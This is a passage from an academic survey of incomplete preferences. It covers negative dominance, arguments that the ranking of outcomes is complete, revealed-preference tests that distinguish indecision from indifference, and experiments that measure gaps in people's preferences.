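In Hare's case the left box might contain something better than what the right box might contain, since A⁺ is better than A. The two prizes just never occur in the same state. There is no such pair when the agent prefers an even chance of A or B to C, because neither A nor B is better than C. That preference violates a principle that Lederman introduced:

- **Negative dominance.** If an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, it strictly prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second.

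This is hard to dispute when preferences are complete, because if no prize in the first lottery is better than any prize in the second, then every prize in the second is at least as good as every prize in the first.

Lederman argues that the principle remains plausible when preferences have gaps. Offered A, B and C, the agent can't decide. Replacing A and B with a coin flip between them makes the choice clear, although the agent doesn't like gambling and will still end up with A, B or C. Expected scores also leave out how the scores are combined in each prize. An even chance of (4, 4) or (1, 1) has the same expected scores as an even chance of A or B, but includes a prize that is clearly better than C.

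One might conclude that agents with gaps shouldn't use expected scores. But independence leads to the same violation even if we use averages only for gambles on a single good. In Lederman's example, Mira can't rank her present collection against gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles, written (4, −2), or against the reverse, (−2, 4). The proof shows that she must nevertheless prefer an even chance of these two trades to keeping what she has:

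1. Gaining or losing four matchsticks with equal probability is worth nothing to her, and so is the same gamble with marbles. By independence, equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) are also worth nothing.
2. Improve two of these prizes, replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4). She must prefer the new gamble to what she has.
3. Regroup its four prizes. Both (−4, 4) and (0, 4) include four extra marbles, so an even chance of the two is a gamble on matchsticks alone, worth (−2, 4). The other two prizes both include four extra matchsticks, and an even chance of them is worth (4, −2).
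4. By independence, the new gamble is as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), so she must prefer that too.

Lederman proves similar results for agents who are averse to risk or value additional items less and less.

Someone who keeps independence must accept that a lottery can be better than a sure prize even when none of the lottery's possible prizes is better than the sure one. This is easier to accept if each utility function is a way of making the agent's preferences precise, since every weighting puts A or B above C. Francis and Gustafsson also give an example in which negative dominance looks wrong. A job candidate can choose between a sure package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so somebody who values both money and holidays linearly could sensibly prefer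 the sure package, even if they can't rank it against either of the gamble's outcomes.

Someone who keeps negative dominance must give up independence, and Lederman shows that a fairly strong theory of this kind is consistent. Under this theory, which keeps stochastic dominance, an agent values a lottery at its expected scores only if she can rank all its prizes against each other. Mira is then indifferent between her collection and the gamble on matchsticks, and between her collection and the gamble on marbles, but not between her collection and an even chance of playing one gamble or the other. A concern for security can explain violations of independence in the Allais paradox, but Lederman doesn't see how it could explain the violations in this theory. Lederman has also found no simple formula for the theory in terms of utility functions.

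An agent can satisfy both principles if it leaves enough comparisons undecided. Suppose its set of utility functions contains every function that never decreases when either score rises. One of these functions gives a prize a utility of 1 if both its scores are at least 2, and 0 otherwise. C is better than any lottery between A and B according to that function, so the agent doesn't prefer the lottery to C. But this agent can't be risk-neutral, even in gambles on one good.

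### From negative dominance to completeness

Other philosophers give up gaps instead. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use negative dominance to argue that the ranking of outcomes from better to worse is complete. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and let artist⁺ be a slightly better artist's life. A fair coin determines the lives of two people:

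| Lottery and person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | Artist | Banker |
| Lottery 1, second person | Banker | Artist |
| Lottery 2, first person | Artist⁺ | Banker |
| Lottery 2, second person | Artist | Banker |

Besides negative dominance, the argument has three main premises:

- **Personal good.** If everyone has the same chance of existing in both lotteries, and one lottery gives some people stochastically better lives and everyone else equally good chances, that lottery is better.
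- **Transmission.** If two lives are incomparable, so are two outcomes that differ only in which of these lives one person has.
- **Small improvements.** Some slight improvement or worsening of one person's life leaves an outcome incomparable with the outcomes it was incomparable with before.

By transmission, a pair of artists and a pair of bankers are each incomparable with one artist and one banker. By the premise about small improvements, this remains true when one of the two artists has a slightly better life. (If only a slight worsening preserves incomparability, the argument is similar.) No outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1, so by negative dominance Lottery 2 isn't better. But Lottery 2 gives the first person an even chance of artist⁺ or banker, where Lottery 1 gives an even chance of artist or banker, and it gives the second person the same chances as Lottery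 1. By personal good, Lottery 2 is therefore better, which is a contradiction. So if the premises are true, the two lives can't be incomparable.

The contradiction has the same structure as the choice between C and an even chance of A or B. Suppose the lives score like A and B, and each outcome's scores are the sums of its members' scores. Lottery 1 always gives (5, 5). Lottery 2 gives (8.5, 2.5) or (2, 8), which averages (5.25, 5.25). A set of utility functions therefore satisfies personal good here but violates negative dominance.

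Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to whole populations and to theories on which adding a person can make two outcomes incomparable. They also consider how a defender of gaps might respond. One option is to reject the principle of personal good, as Bader told them he would. Egalitarians already have a reason to reject it. Suppose one coin toss gives two people either 1 each or nothing each, while another gives slightly more than 1 to one of them and nothing to the other. The principle favours the second toss, even though it always leaves them unequal. But this reason has no obvious connection with gaps. The egalitarian objection can also be avoided by making a life in Lottery 1 worse instead of improving one in Lottery 2, so that the lottery that is better for people is also at least as equal.

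They think it more natural for believers in gaps to reject negative dominance and replace it with the weaker principle that one lottery is better than another only if, under every completion, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lottery 2 meets this condition. If a completion ranks the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, two artists are better than one of each. Otherwise, two bankers are better than one of each. This response suits people who regard gaps as vagueness. It isn't open to Schoenfield or to Bales and colleagues, because they accept statewise maximality, which implies negative dominance.

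Francis and Gustafsson offer a counterexample to negative dominance. Suppose a higher quality of life makes an outcome better, but a large enough difference in population size makes two outcomes incomparable. A gamble gives an even chance of a population much smaller or much larger than a given one, with a higher quality of life either way. If the expected size is the same as that of the given population, the gamble seems better because quality of life is certain to be higher, yet neither of its outcomes is better.

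Negative dominance and personal good can also conflict when all outcomes are comparable, if a lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery in which each person, if they exist, has a two-thirds chance of a life worth 1 and a one-third chance of a life worth −1. The possible populations grow so that people with bad lives always outnumber the others by one, so total welfare is certain to be −1. Reversing every sign gives a lottery that is worse for each person but has a certain total of 1. Personal good implies that the first lottery is better, but if welfare adds up, negative dominance implies that it is not. At least one of the two principles therefore has exceptions even without incomparability, and Tarsney and colleagues concede that this arguably weakens its appeal in finite cases too.

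## Telling indecision from indifference by observed choices

The rules for choosing assume we know which options an agent leaves unranked. An observer who sees only behaviour must infer this, and a single choice of A over B is consistent with preferring A, being indifferent between them, or not having ranked them. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, notes that a person with complete preferences could have made any selection that an undecided person makes. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, holds that one-shot choices can never distinguish indifference from the absence of a ranking. An agent that is indifferent or has no ranking lacks a strict preference, so it may take either option.

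The same problem affects methods that learn a person's priorities from pairwise comparisons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that if people have to pick one option from every pair, their answers don't show whether they were indifferent or torn. The method may learn the wrong priorities if people resolve their indecision in a way its model doesn't allow for.

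### Adding a small bonus

Leonard Savage suggested in 1954 that an observer could detect indifference by adding a little money to the option the agent didn't take. If the agent was indifferent, any bonus, however small, should reverse the choice. If it strictly preferred the option it took, a small enough bonus should leave the choice unchanged.

Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, turns this suggestion into a theorem. The paper separates what an agent chooses from what it likes, and assumes only that the agent never passes over an option it strictly likes better. Suppose somebody always takes the bundle of two goods with the larger total quantity and, when the totals are equal, the one with more of the first good. Taking more of the first good might reflect a taste for it or might just be a way of breaking ties. But when the totals are equal, adding any amount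 of the second good to the rejected bundle, however small, reverses the choice. Danan proves that if tastes are complete and continuous, and every option has slightly better ones nearby, choices determine tastes uniquely. Under these conditions, a choice that any slight improvement to the rejected option would reverse shows indifference, so this person cares only about the total.

If an agent has gaps in its preferences, an observer using the bonus test can mistake a habit for a preference. The five-prize agent may habitually choose B over both A and A⁺, and an observer who assumed its preferences were complete would conclude that it prefers B. Choosing B over A⁺ rules out indifference between A and B, but the observer needs other evidence to tell a gap from a strict preference.

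### Choices from several menus

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, look for that evidence in choices from different menus. Call an option choosable from a menu if the agent would be willing to take it. The standard theory of choice relies on the revealed preference axiom, and Eliaz and Ok replace it with a weaker one:

- **Weak axiom of revealed preference.** An option y on a menu must be choosable if, for some choosable option x on that menu, y is choosable from at least one menu that contains x.
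- **Weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority.** An option y on a menu must be choosable if, for every choosable option x on that menu, y is choosable from at least one menu that contains x.

Suppose there are finitely many options and the observer knows which ones the agent is willing to choose from every possible menu. The choices satisfy the revealed preference axiom exactly when the agent has complete preferences and chooses an optimal option. They satisfy the non-inferiority axiom exactly when the agent's preferences form a preorder, possibly incomplete, and the agent chooses a maximal option.

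The difference shows up with only three prizes. The table lists the choosable options for an agent who is indifferent between A and B and for the five-prize agent, who has a gap between them:

| Menu | Indifferent between A and B | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B | A, B |
| A and A⁺ | A⁺ | A⁺ |
| A⁺ and B | A⁺ | A⁺, B |
| A, A⁺ and B | A⁺ | A⁺, B |

The agent with the gap violates the revealed preference axiom. B is choosable from the menu of all three, and A is choosable when B is the only alternative, so the axiom requires A to be choosable from the menu of all three too. The non-inferiority axiom doesn't require this, because A⁺ is also choosable from that menu, and A is never choosable when A⁺ is available.

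*Preordens Regulares e Indiferença Comportamental* (Ribeiro 2016) describes indifference directly in terms of such choices. Two options are behaviourally indifferent if swapping one for the other on any menu changes nothing else. They must be choosable from the same menus, and the same other options must be choosable alongside them. A and B fail the first condition, because B is choosable alongside A⁺ but A is not. A⁺ and B fail the second, because A is choosable alongside B but not alongside A⁺. Neither pair contains a strict preference, so both pairs are gaps.

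This inference requires a further property, which Eliaz and Ok call regularity. For any two unranked options, there must be a third that the agent strictly ranks against one of them but not against the other. A⁺ is such an option for A and B. If A, B and C were the only prizes, there would be no such option, and the agent could choose any of the three from any menu containing it, just as if it were indifferent between them. Adding a prize that scores (5, 5) wouldn't help, because it is better than all three.

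Ribeiro proves that for every preorder there is exactly one regular preorder that keeps all its rankings and has the same strict preferences. The regular one treats two options as indifferent whenever transitivity allows. Both preorders lead to the same choices, so regularity places no limit on the behaviour that the theory can explain. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), the published article by Ribeiro and Gil Riella, makes the same argument and helps reconcile Eliaz and Ok with Mandler. Choices from menus reveal only strict preferences, so the observer needs another principle to sort the remaining pairs into indifference and indecision.

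Ribeiro also finds the non-inferiority axiom too strong for some infinite menus. Suppose an agent can't rank B against any sum of money. On a menu of B and every sum below one dollar, only B is choosable, because every sum on the menu has a larger one beside it. But 50 cents is choosable when B is the only alternative, so the axiom wrongly requires it to be choosable from the larger menu. Ribeiro's replacement applies only when, for every other option on the menu, the option in question is choosable from some menu containing both. A separate axiom requires strict choices between pairs to be transitive.

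Some agents with incomplete preferences violate even the weaker axioms, because those axioms assume that an agent may choose any maximal option. E-admissibility forbids choosing C when A and B are both available, so an observer who applied the non-inferiority axiom would conclude that an agent following E-admissibility wasn't maximising any preorder.

The choices in the table also have another explanation. Suppose we say that an agent considers x at least as good as y whenever it doesn't strictly prefer y. The agent's preferences are then complete, but its indifference isn't transitive, as with the coffee drinker who can't taste the difference a single grain of sugar makes. Ribeiro points out that this relation produces the same choices as the incomplete preorder. The test therefore can't distinguish indecision from an inability to notice small differences unless we assume that indifference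 is transitive.

An observer usually sees only the option a person takes, not the others they would have been willing to take. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, therefore lets people select several options. Anyone who selects the whole menu gets a random item from it, while anyone who selects only part of it can later take one of their selections without losing any money. Someone with complete preferences then has no reason to select the whole menu unless they like every item equally. The design doesn't settle what someone with incomplete preferences would do, since they might also accept a random item. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, propose tests for when the observer may see only some of a person's choices from each menu.

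### Sequences of trades

Mandler distinguishes indifference from indecision by what can happen when an agent trades repeatedly. Suppose the agent has no strict preference between x and y. The agent is indifferent between them if every option better than one is also better than the other, and every option worse than one is also worse than the other. Otherwise, the agent is undecided between them.

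A swap between indifferent options never creates a loss:

1. Suppose the agent started with z and swaps x for y, and y is worse than z. Then x was already worse than z, so the agent had made a loss before the swap.
2. Suppose the agent swaps x for y and later trades y for w, which is worse than x. Then w is also worse than y, so the later trade would have caused a loss without the swap.

A swap across a gap can create one. Suppose that z is better than x but not better than y. Then y isn't better than z either, because that would make y better than x. The agent may therefore swap z for y, which does no harm by itself. If it then swaps y for x, it ends up with something worse than z. With A⁺ as z, B as y and A as x, this is the familiar path from A⁺ to B to A. (If the option that separates x from y is a worse one, a similar path leads to a loss.)

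*The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (Mandler 2025), a chapter of *Economics without Preferences*, presents an operational test for incomplete preferences. If an observer knows that an agent prefers A⁺ to A, and sees it trade A⁺ for B and then B for A, the observer can infer that its preferences are incomplete. An agent with a complete and transitive ranking that never accepts anything worse couldn't have ended up with A. But an agent that never makes such a losing sequence of trades may still have incomplete preferences, because it may not have received the offers that would lead to the loss.

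The agent may also refuse to trade. In the introduction to the book *Marginal Utility Matters*, Mandler recommends the same behaviour as Bewley's inertia assumption, so that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid harmful sequences of trades. An agent that follows this advice keeps A⁺ when offered B, so an observer waiting for it to trade at a loss never sees it do so.

Elliott Thornley's version of the test doesn't require a loss. Suppose an observer knows that an agent strictly prefers A plus a dollar to A:

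1. The agent chooses A from a menu of A and B.
2. The observer offers to swap A for B, and the agent accepts. Together the two decisions suggest that it strictly prefers neither option.
3. The observer offers to swap B for A plus a dollar. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, the dollar would make it accept.
4. The agent declines, so there is a gap between A and B.

Unlike Savage's bonus, the second step shows that the initial choice of A didn't reflect a strict preference. But if the agent accepts the dollar, the result is inconclusive, because the dollar may have made up for a difference in value between the options.

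Mandler also argues that gaps are much more common than ties. For example, two people deciding on a film may each tell the other to choose because they are "indifferent". In the textbook theory of consumers, such indifference should almost never occur. If preferences are complete and continuous and more of every good is better, the bundles as good as a given one form a thin curve, and two bundles will rarely lie on the same curve. But a gap usually persists if either bundle changes slightly. So on Mandler's view, people who lack a strict preference are more likely to have a gap than a tie, even if they call it indifference.

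Gerasimou's *On the indifference relation in Bewley preferences* supports this by showing that, under general conditions, an agent in Bewley's model can't be indifferent between two different monetary acts if its set of priors extends in every possible direction. When the only states are rain and dry weather, any range of probabilities does so. If an agent's probability of rain runs from 0.3 to 0.6, two acts can have equal expected utility at every probability in that range only if their payoffs match both when it rains and when it stays dry. So if this agent has no preference between two different bets, it must be undecided between them.

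### Postponing the choice

All these tests require the agent to choose an option immediately. Danan instead lets the agent postpone the choice, and assumes that it is undecided between x and y exactly when it strictly prefers postponing to committing to either option now. To check that the preference is strict, the observer offers a small bonus for committing immediately. An indifferent agent gains nothing by waiting, so it takes the bonus, while an undecided agent may give up the bonus to keep both options open.

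This test needs fewer observations than the menu test, but it depends on what the agent expects to learn. A patient who has thought for years about whether to have a longer life or a healthier one may see no point in waiting another week, and so would take the bonus and appear indifferent. Conversely, someone with complete preferences may want to wait because they expect news about the options or a change in their tastes. Danan connects postponement with uncertainty about tastes, which an expected utility maximiser can also have.

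Gerasimou (2015), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, uses deferral across several menus. The agent in this model takes an option only if it is optimal, and otherwise chooses nothing. An observer can then classify any two options:

- The agent strictly prefers x to y if, on some menu with both, x is choosable and y is not.
- It is indifferent if, on every menu with both, either both are choosable or neither is, and on some menu both are.
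- It is undecided if neither is ever choosable when the other is available.

This agent takes A when only A is available and B when only B is available, but takes neither from a menu of A and B. The observer can therefore detect the gap without A⁺, so Gerasimou doesn't need regularity. The agent's choices also satisfy a version of the revealed preference axiom, since it never takes A from one menu and B from another when both menus contain A and B. In Eliaz and Ok's model, by contrast, an agent reveals a gap only by violating that axiom.

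But people may also defer because every option is unattractive or because the menu is too complex. Gerasimou models both causes, with agents whose preferences are complete. An agent of the first kind takes its favourite option only if it exceeds some standard of acceptability, and an agent of the second kind defers when the menu exceeds a threshold of complexity. The table assumes that none of the five prizes meets the standard but that (5, 5) does, and that menus of five or more options are too complex:

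| Menu | Gaps | Unattractive options | Complex menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Takes A | Defers | Takes A |
| A and B | Defers | Defers | Takes its favourite |
| All five prizes | Defers | Defers | Defers |
| All five and a prize scoring (5, 5) | Takes the new prize | Takes the new prize | Defers |

Small menus separate the three causes here because complexity depends only on the number of options. If complexity also depended on how long a comparison takes, an overloaded agent might defer when offered A and B as well, and would then be hard to tell from an undecided one. Agents can also fail to answer for other reasons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses Eliaz and Ok's distinction to interpret an expert's feedback to a learning program. It records indifference and incomparability as separate answers and warns against confusing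 incomparability with abstention.

Gerasimou assumes that an undecided agent who eventually has to choose completes its preferences first. Its later choices then look like those of an ordinary utility maximiser, so an observer who sees only those choices can't tell which options the agent was once unable to compare.

### Choice frequencies

People often choose differently when they face the same menu again. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, apply the menu test to such data by treating an option as choosable if the agent takes it with positive probability. Suppose an agent splits its choices evenly between A and B, and evenly between A⁺ and B, but always takes A⁺ over A. From all three, it takes A⁺ and B half the time each. Indifference can't explain this, because an agent indifferent between B and each of the other two would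 also be indifferent between A⁺ and A. Ok and Tserenjigmid conclude that it is much more reasonable to think the agent is undecided about B.

The criterion for telling indifference from a gap between two options x and y uses only choices from pairs. In both cases, the agent sometimes takes x and sometimes takes y when offered the two. It is indifferent if, for every third option z, it always takes x over z exactly when it always takes y over z, and never takes x over z exactly when it never takes y over z. If either condition fails for some z, there is a gap.

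The criterion depends only on whether each probability is positive, so it is very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the agent above takes A over A⁺ one time in ten, and also occasionally takes A from the menu of all three. Every option then has a positive probability on every menu, so the agent counts as indifferent between all of them. Similarly, an agent that takes x over y 99 per cent of the time may count as indifferent, although it more plausibly prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat the criterion as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation by indifference or indecision.

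They also consider agents with complete preferences who sometimes try options they like less. These agents take their favourite option most often and never take a worse option more often than a better one. On this explanation, an even split means indifference. It therefore can't account for the agent that splits evenly between B and each of the others but takes A⁺ more often than A on every menu, even if it sometimes takes A. Using frequencies excludes this explanation by complete preferences, which the cruder criterion would leave open.

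Changing tastes are a more serious rival explanation. Suppose an agent judges everything by u₁ on half of all days and by u₂ on the others. It always takes A⁺ over A, but between A and B it takes each on half the days. Its choices from A, A⁺ and B have the same frequencies that seemed to show indecision, yet it has a complete ranking every day. The agent also takes C over A on half the days and C over B on the other half, but it never takes C when A and B are both available. That violates Ok and Tserenjigmid's axioms for choosing maximal options, but an undecided agent that follows E-admissibility could make the same choices.

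Ok and Tserenjigmid show that the axioms also hold on every menu in other models of random choice, including Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects and models in which an agent adds a random error to each option's utility before picking the one with the highest total. Choices that satisfy the axioms are therefore consistent with an incomplete preference, but they don't prove that one produced them.

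### What the observer has to assume

Thornley's test also depends on stable preferences. Somebody might prefer A on Monday but prefer B by more than a dollar on Tuesday. They would choose A, swap it for B and then decline A plus a dollar, all without having a gap. Making the offers in quick succession and repeating them in a different order both help. Danan's test can work with a single decision to postpone, but it is vulnerable to changes of taste that the agent expects.

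Every test that uses a sweetening also requires the observer to know that the agent prefers A⁺ to A. In the menu and frequency tests, the observer can learn this from the agent's choice of A⁺ over A. Thornley's test starts from that assumption. Money is a convenient sweetener because nearly everybody prefers more of it, but the amount must be large enough for the agent to notice and small enough that an undecided agent does not come to prefer A⁺ to the alternative.

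Inertia blocks Thornley's second step, because an agent that holds A and has a gap between A and B won't swap A for B. The observer can instead vary what the agent starts with. If the agent keeps A when it starts with A, and keeps B when it starts with B even if offered A⁺, Bewley's model implies a gap. But a person with complete preferences who finds trading a nuisance might do the same, and the extra dollar in A⁺ distinguishes the two only if it outweighs the nuisance. Postponement has a related weakness, since waiting may be the default people stick to.

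An agent's foresight or memory can mislead an observer about whether it has gaps. An agent that prefers A to B may still swap A for B if it expects somebody to offer B⁺ for B later. While it waits, it may decline A plus a dollar and so appear to have a gap. An agent that does have gaps can avoid losses by remembering what it gave up. After swapping A⁺ for B, it refuses to swap B for A, and an observer who sees only this refusal might think it prefers B to A. Danan's test, by contrast, works only if the agent looks ahead, because otherwise it has no reason to pay for flexibility.

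The tests also assume that A is the same option each time it appears. If keeping A and getting it back after a swap count as different outcomes, an observer can describe any sequence of decisions as maximising some complete preference, such as one that ranks what the agent actually did above everything else. Sen's example of the guest and the comfortable chair shows that such distinctions are sometimes reasonable. The observer therefore has to decide which differences between situations the agent could care about before treating any pattern of choices as evidence of a gap in the agent's preferences.

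## Experiments that measure indecision and indifference

Experimenters can separate indecision from indifference only if they let people do more than choose one option. In the main experiments so far, people could say that they didn't know, select several options, put off the choice or leave it to chance. People may also do these things for reasons unrelated to gaps in their preferences, so how experimenters pay their subjects matters as much as what they ask them.

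### Answering "I don't know"

If an experimenter picks at random for everybody who answers "I don't know", people who like randomising will give that answer too. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoid this problem with an unusual form of payment. Their 639 online participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, they could rank either gamble first, rank both the same, or say that they didn't know. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from these rankings and used the estimate to choose a gamble for that person from options they had never compared. It ignored "don't know" answers, so people had a reason to rank two gambles only if the ranking reflected what they wanted.

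One comparison was between a gamble paying $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paying $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. For someone who puts the probability of a verb at one third, the second gamble is better if utility equals money, and the first is better if utility is the logarithm of money. If they are unsure about their attitude to risk, they may therefore have a gap in their preferences. Someone who is sure that utility equals money may also have a gap if they think the probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.4, because the ranking reverses at about 0.36.

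Thirty-nine per cent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but only in 3.3 of 50 comparisons on average. Two checks suggest that participants distinguished this answer from indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent called the two equal and under 1 per cent said they didn't know. In a separate group, people compared two gambles that each paid $14 in one state and a different hidden amount in the other, and 36 per cent said they didn't know. People also tended to report indifference between gambles with similar payoffs and to answer "don't know" when the payoffs were very different.

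To find out whether the gaps came from imprecise beliefs or imprecise tastes, the experimenters asked people how likely a verb was and whether they were certain of their answer. Of those who were uncertain, 43 per cent had reported a gap, compared with 36 per cent of those who were certain. The experimenters then told new participants the exact odds, and 37 per cent still reported a gap. If imprecise beliefs were the main cause, this figure should have been much lower. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute the remaining gaps to imprecise tastes, but they count every cause except uncertainty about the odds as "tastes". Someone who knows their attitude to risk but can't work out which gamble suits it would also answer "don't know".

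The same people also compared all the gambles without the option to state indifference or answer "don't know". In 14 per cent of the comparisons in which they had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. If every such reversal is a sign that the person could not rank the two gambles, 98 per cent of people had incomplete preferences.

That figure is weak evidence, because a few careless answers are enough to produce it. Somebody with complete preferences who slips once in 15 comparisons has more than a 95 per cent chance of at least one reversal in 45 comparisons. Slips seem to have been common. When one gamble paid more than another in both states, people reported a strict preference for it only 89 per cent of the time. A better reason to connect reversals with gaps is that the more often people answered "don't know" about a gamble, the more often others reversed their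 ranking of it, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83 in the two halves of the experiment. But people also make more mistakes when two gambles are nearly equal in value, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't distinguish gaps from random variation in choice.

### Selecting several options, or none

The other approach is to infer gaps in a person's preferences from their choices across many menus. In Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues' *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, some people had to choose a real product from every menu, while others could pay a small cost to defer. Those who could defer generally chose more consistently, and a model of incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than utility maximisation did. But people could select only one product at a time, so the design couldn't separate indifference from indecision.

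Gerasimou added the option of selecting several items. The items were six bundles of gift cards, each worth £20, and people saw 50 menus of two, three or four bundles. At the end, they received £2.40 and a bundle from one randomly drawn menu. They lost half the cash if they then wanted a bundle they hadn't selected from that menu. In the forced-choice treatment, people had to select at least one bundle from every menu. In the free-choice treatment, they could also select nothing, at a small expected cost. The analysis covers 273 people, 138 in the forced-choice treatment and 135 in the free-choice treatment.

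Hardly anybody makes 50 perfectly consistent decisions, so the analysis looks for the preference that comes closest to explaining each person's selections:

1. A computer lists every possible preference over the six bundles. There are 4,683 complete rankings and 209,527 preorders.
2. For each preference, it works out which bundles the person should have selected from each menu. It does this for an agent with complete preferences and for two kinds of agent with gaps, one that accepts any maximal option and one that takes only an optimal option and otherwise defers.
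3. It compares the predictions with the actual selections and adds up the mistakes. A partly correct prediction counts as a fraction of a mistake. For example, if a model predicts A and B but the person selects only A, that counts as half a mistake.
4. The preference with the lowest total is the best match. A model explains a person if the total is no more than 5, a tenth of the decisions.

This limit is strict, because none of 10,000 simulated people who chose at random in each treatment scored below 13.9. A person whose choices fit complete and incomplete preferences equally well is classified as having complete preferences.

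| Best explanation | Forced choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 61 (44%) | 30 (22%) |
| Gaps, accepts any maximal option | 16 (12%) | 7 (5%) |
| Gaps, takes an optimal option or defers | 0 | 37 (27%) |
| None of these | 61 (44%) | 61 (45%) |

Gerasimou (2026) finds in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* that around 55 per cent of participants across both treatments could be explained by one of the models. Complete preferences best explained 33 per cent of participants, and incomplete preferences 22 per cent. About four-fifths of the participants explained by a model were indifferent between at least two bundles, including many whose preferences were incomplete. Among the 37 who deferred when no option was optimal, 30 had best-matching preferences that included both indecision and indifference. Of the 23 who accepted any maximal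 option, 16 had preferences that meet Eliaz and Ok's regularity condition, which allows an observer to tell indecision from indifference.

The proportion of people with gaps in their preferences was 12 per cent in the forced-choice treatment and 33 per cent in the free-choice treatment, where they could defer. People may also defer for other reasons. If large menus overwhelmed them, we would expect them to defer more often as menus grew, but they deferred from 12 per cent of the menus with two bundles and only 4 per cent of those with four. People who defer when nothing is good enough could produce this pattern, because a larger menu is more likely to contain something acceptable.

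The classifications were also unstable. Of the 74 people in the free-choice treatment whose decisions a model could explain, only 15 had the same best-fitting model for the first half of their decisions, the second half, and all 50 together. Another 17 seemed to have gaps in their preferences in the first half and complete preferences in the second. Gerasimou suggests that some people learned what they liked during the experiment. Their gaps may have been real and then closed within an hour or so.

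An experiment by Bouacida suggests the opposite. People chose among four paid tasks and earned a small bonus for each additional task they selected from a menu. A random draw then assigned them one of the tasks they had selected. For 18 per cent of the subjects, this method identified everything they were willing to choose, and for another 40 per cent it gave upper and lower bounds. If we treat the bonus as negligible, complete preferences could explain 40 per cent of the observed patterns of choice. Incomplete preferences explained no more, and neither did a model in which people can't notice small differences.

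The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Bouacida's subjects couldn't defer, and the test required their choices to fit a model exactly. Gerasimou's forced-choice treatment gives a similar result by that standard, since all five people whose choices fitted a model exactly had complete preferences. Gerasimou's evidence for incomplete preferences comes from people who could defer and from people whose choices fitted a model only approximately.

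### Ruling out complete preferences

People with complete preferences may also want to randomise, because randomising can protect them against uncertainty. This complicated an experiment in which Cettolin and Riedl tested Bewley's model with bets on the colour of a ball from an urn of unknown composition. Subjects compared their bet with lotteries at various known odds and could choose to randomise between the two. About half behaved as Bewley's model predicts. But *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) explains that randomising at a range of odds is inconsistent with expected utility and the worst-case rule, but not with more general models of complete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl therefore also measured how much people would pay to randomise, and took a refusal to pay anything as a sign of incomplete preferences. However, someone with complete preferences who gains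 only slightly from hedging might also refuse.

Halevy and colleagues instead worked out what people with complete preferences could do, and counted the choices that fell outside those limits. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everybody prefers winning the prize to getting nothing, so any gap in the students' preferences must come from their beliefs. In each of 12 rounds, students answered three questions. In the first two, one for each shape, they stated the odds at which a lottery for the same prize would be as good as a bet on that shape, and they could give a range instead of a single figure. If the computer then drew a lottery with odds inside the range, the student got the lottery or the bet with equal probability. In the third question, they chose one of the two bets or a mixture in any proportion.

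Suppose a student gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both shapes. If the student's preferences are complete and convex, this leads to a contradiction:

1. At odds of 55 per cent, the student could have had the lottery but chose an even chance of the lottery or a bet on the left shape. With complete preferences, this mixture must be at least as good as the lottery.
2. The same is true of an even chance of the lottery or a bet on the right shape.
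3. By convexity, an equal mixture of these two mixtures is also at least as good as the lottery.
4. Half the time, this new mixture gives the 55 per cent lottery. The other half, it gives a bet on a randomly chosen shape, which wins with probability 50 per cent. Its overall chance of winning is 52.5 per cent, so the student can't consider it as good as a 55 per cent chance.

The first step towards the contradiction fails for a student whose preferences have a gap, because choosing the mixture shows only that the lottery isn't strictly better. For a narrower class of complete preferences, which includes the worst-case rule, the upper ends of the two ranges can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

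Students behaved like expected utility maximisers in 53 per cent of rounds. They gave at least one range in 41 per cent, and in 90 per cent of those rounds their answers broke the limits for the narrower class. Their answers also broke the limits for all convex preferences in 43 per cent of those rounds, or about a sixth of all rounds. Overall, 73 per cent of students broke these wider limits at least once, and 42 per cent did so in three or more rounds. Among the 114 students who answered three easy control rounds correctly, 62 per cent broke the wider limits at least once in the other nine rounds, and 30 per cent did so in three or more.

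Two pairs of shapes show the difference between indifference and indecision especially clearly. One pair was of squares and the other of rectangles with almost the same areas as the squares. Students picked the larger shape about equally often, 58 per cent of the time for the squares and 55 per cent for the rectangles. But to judge the rectangles they had to combine two lengths, and they answered the questions differently:

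| Answer | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 per cent for both shapes | 50% | 18% |
| A range for at least one shape | 32% | 54% |
| Outside the limits for convex preferences | 19% | 28% |

An observer who saw only how often students won their bets would have found hardly any difference between the two pairs.

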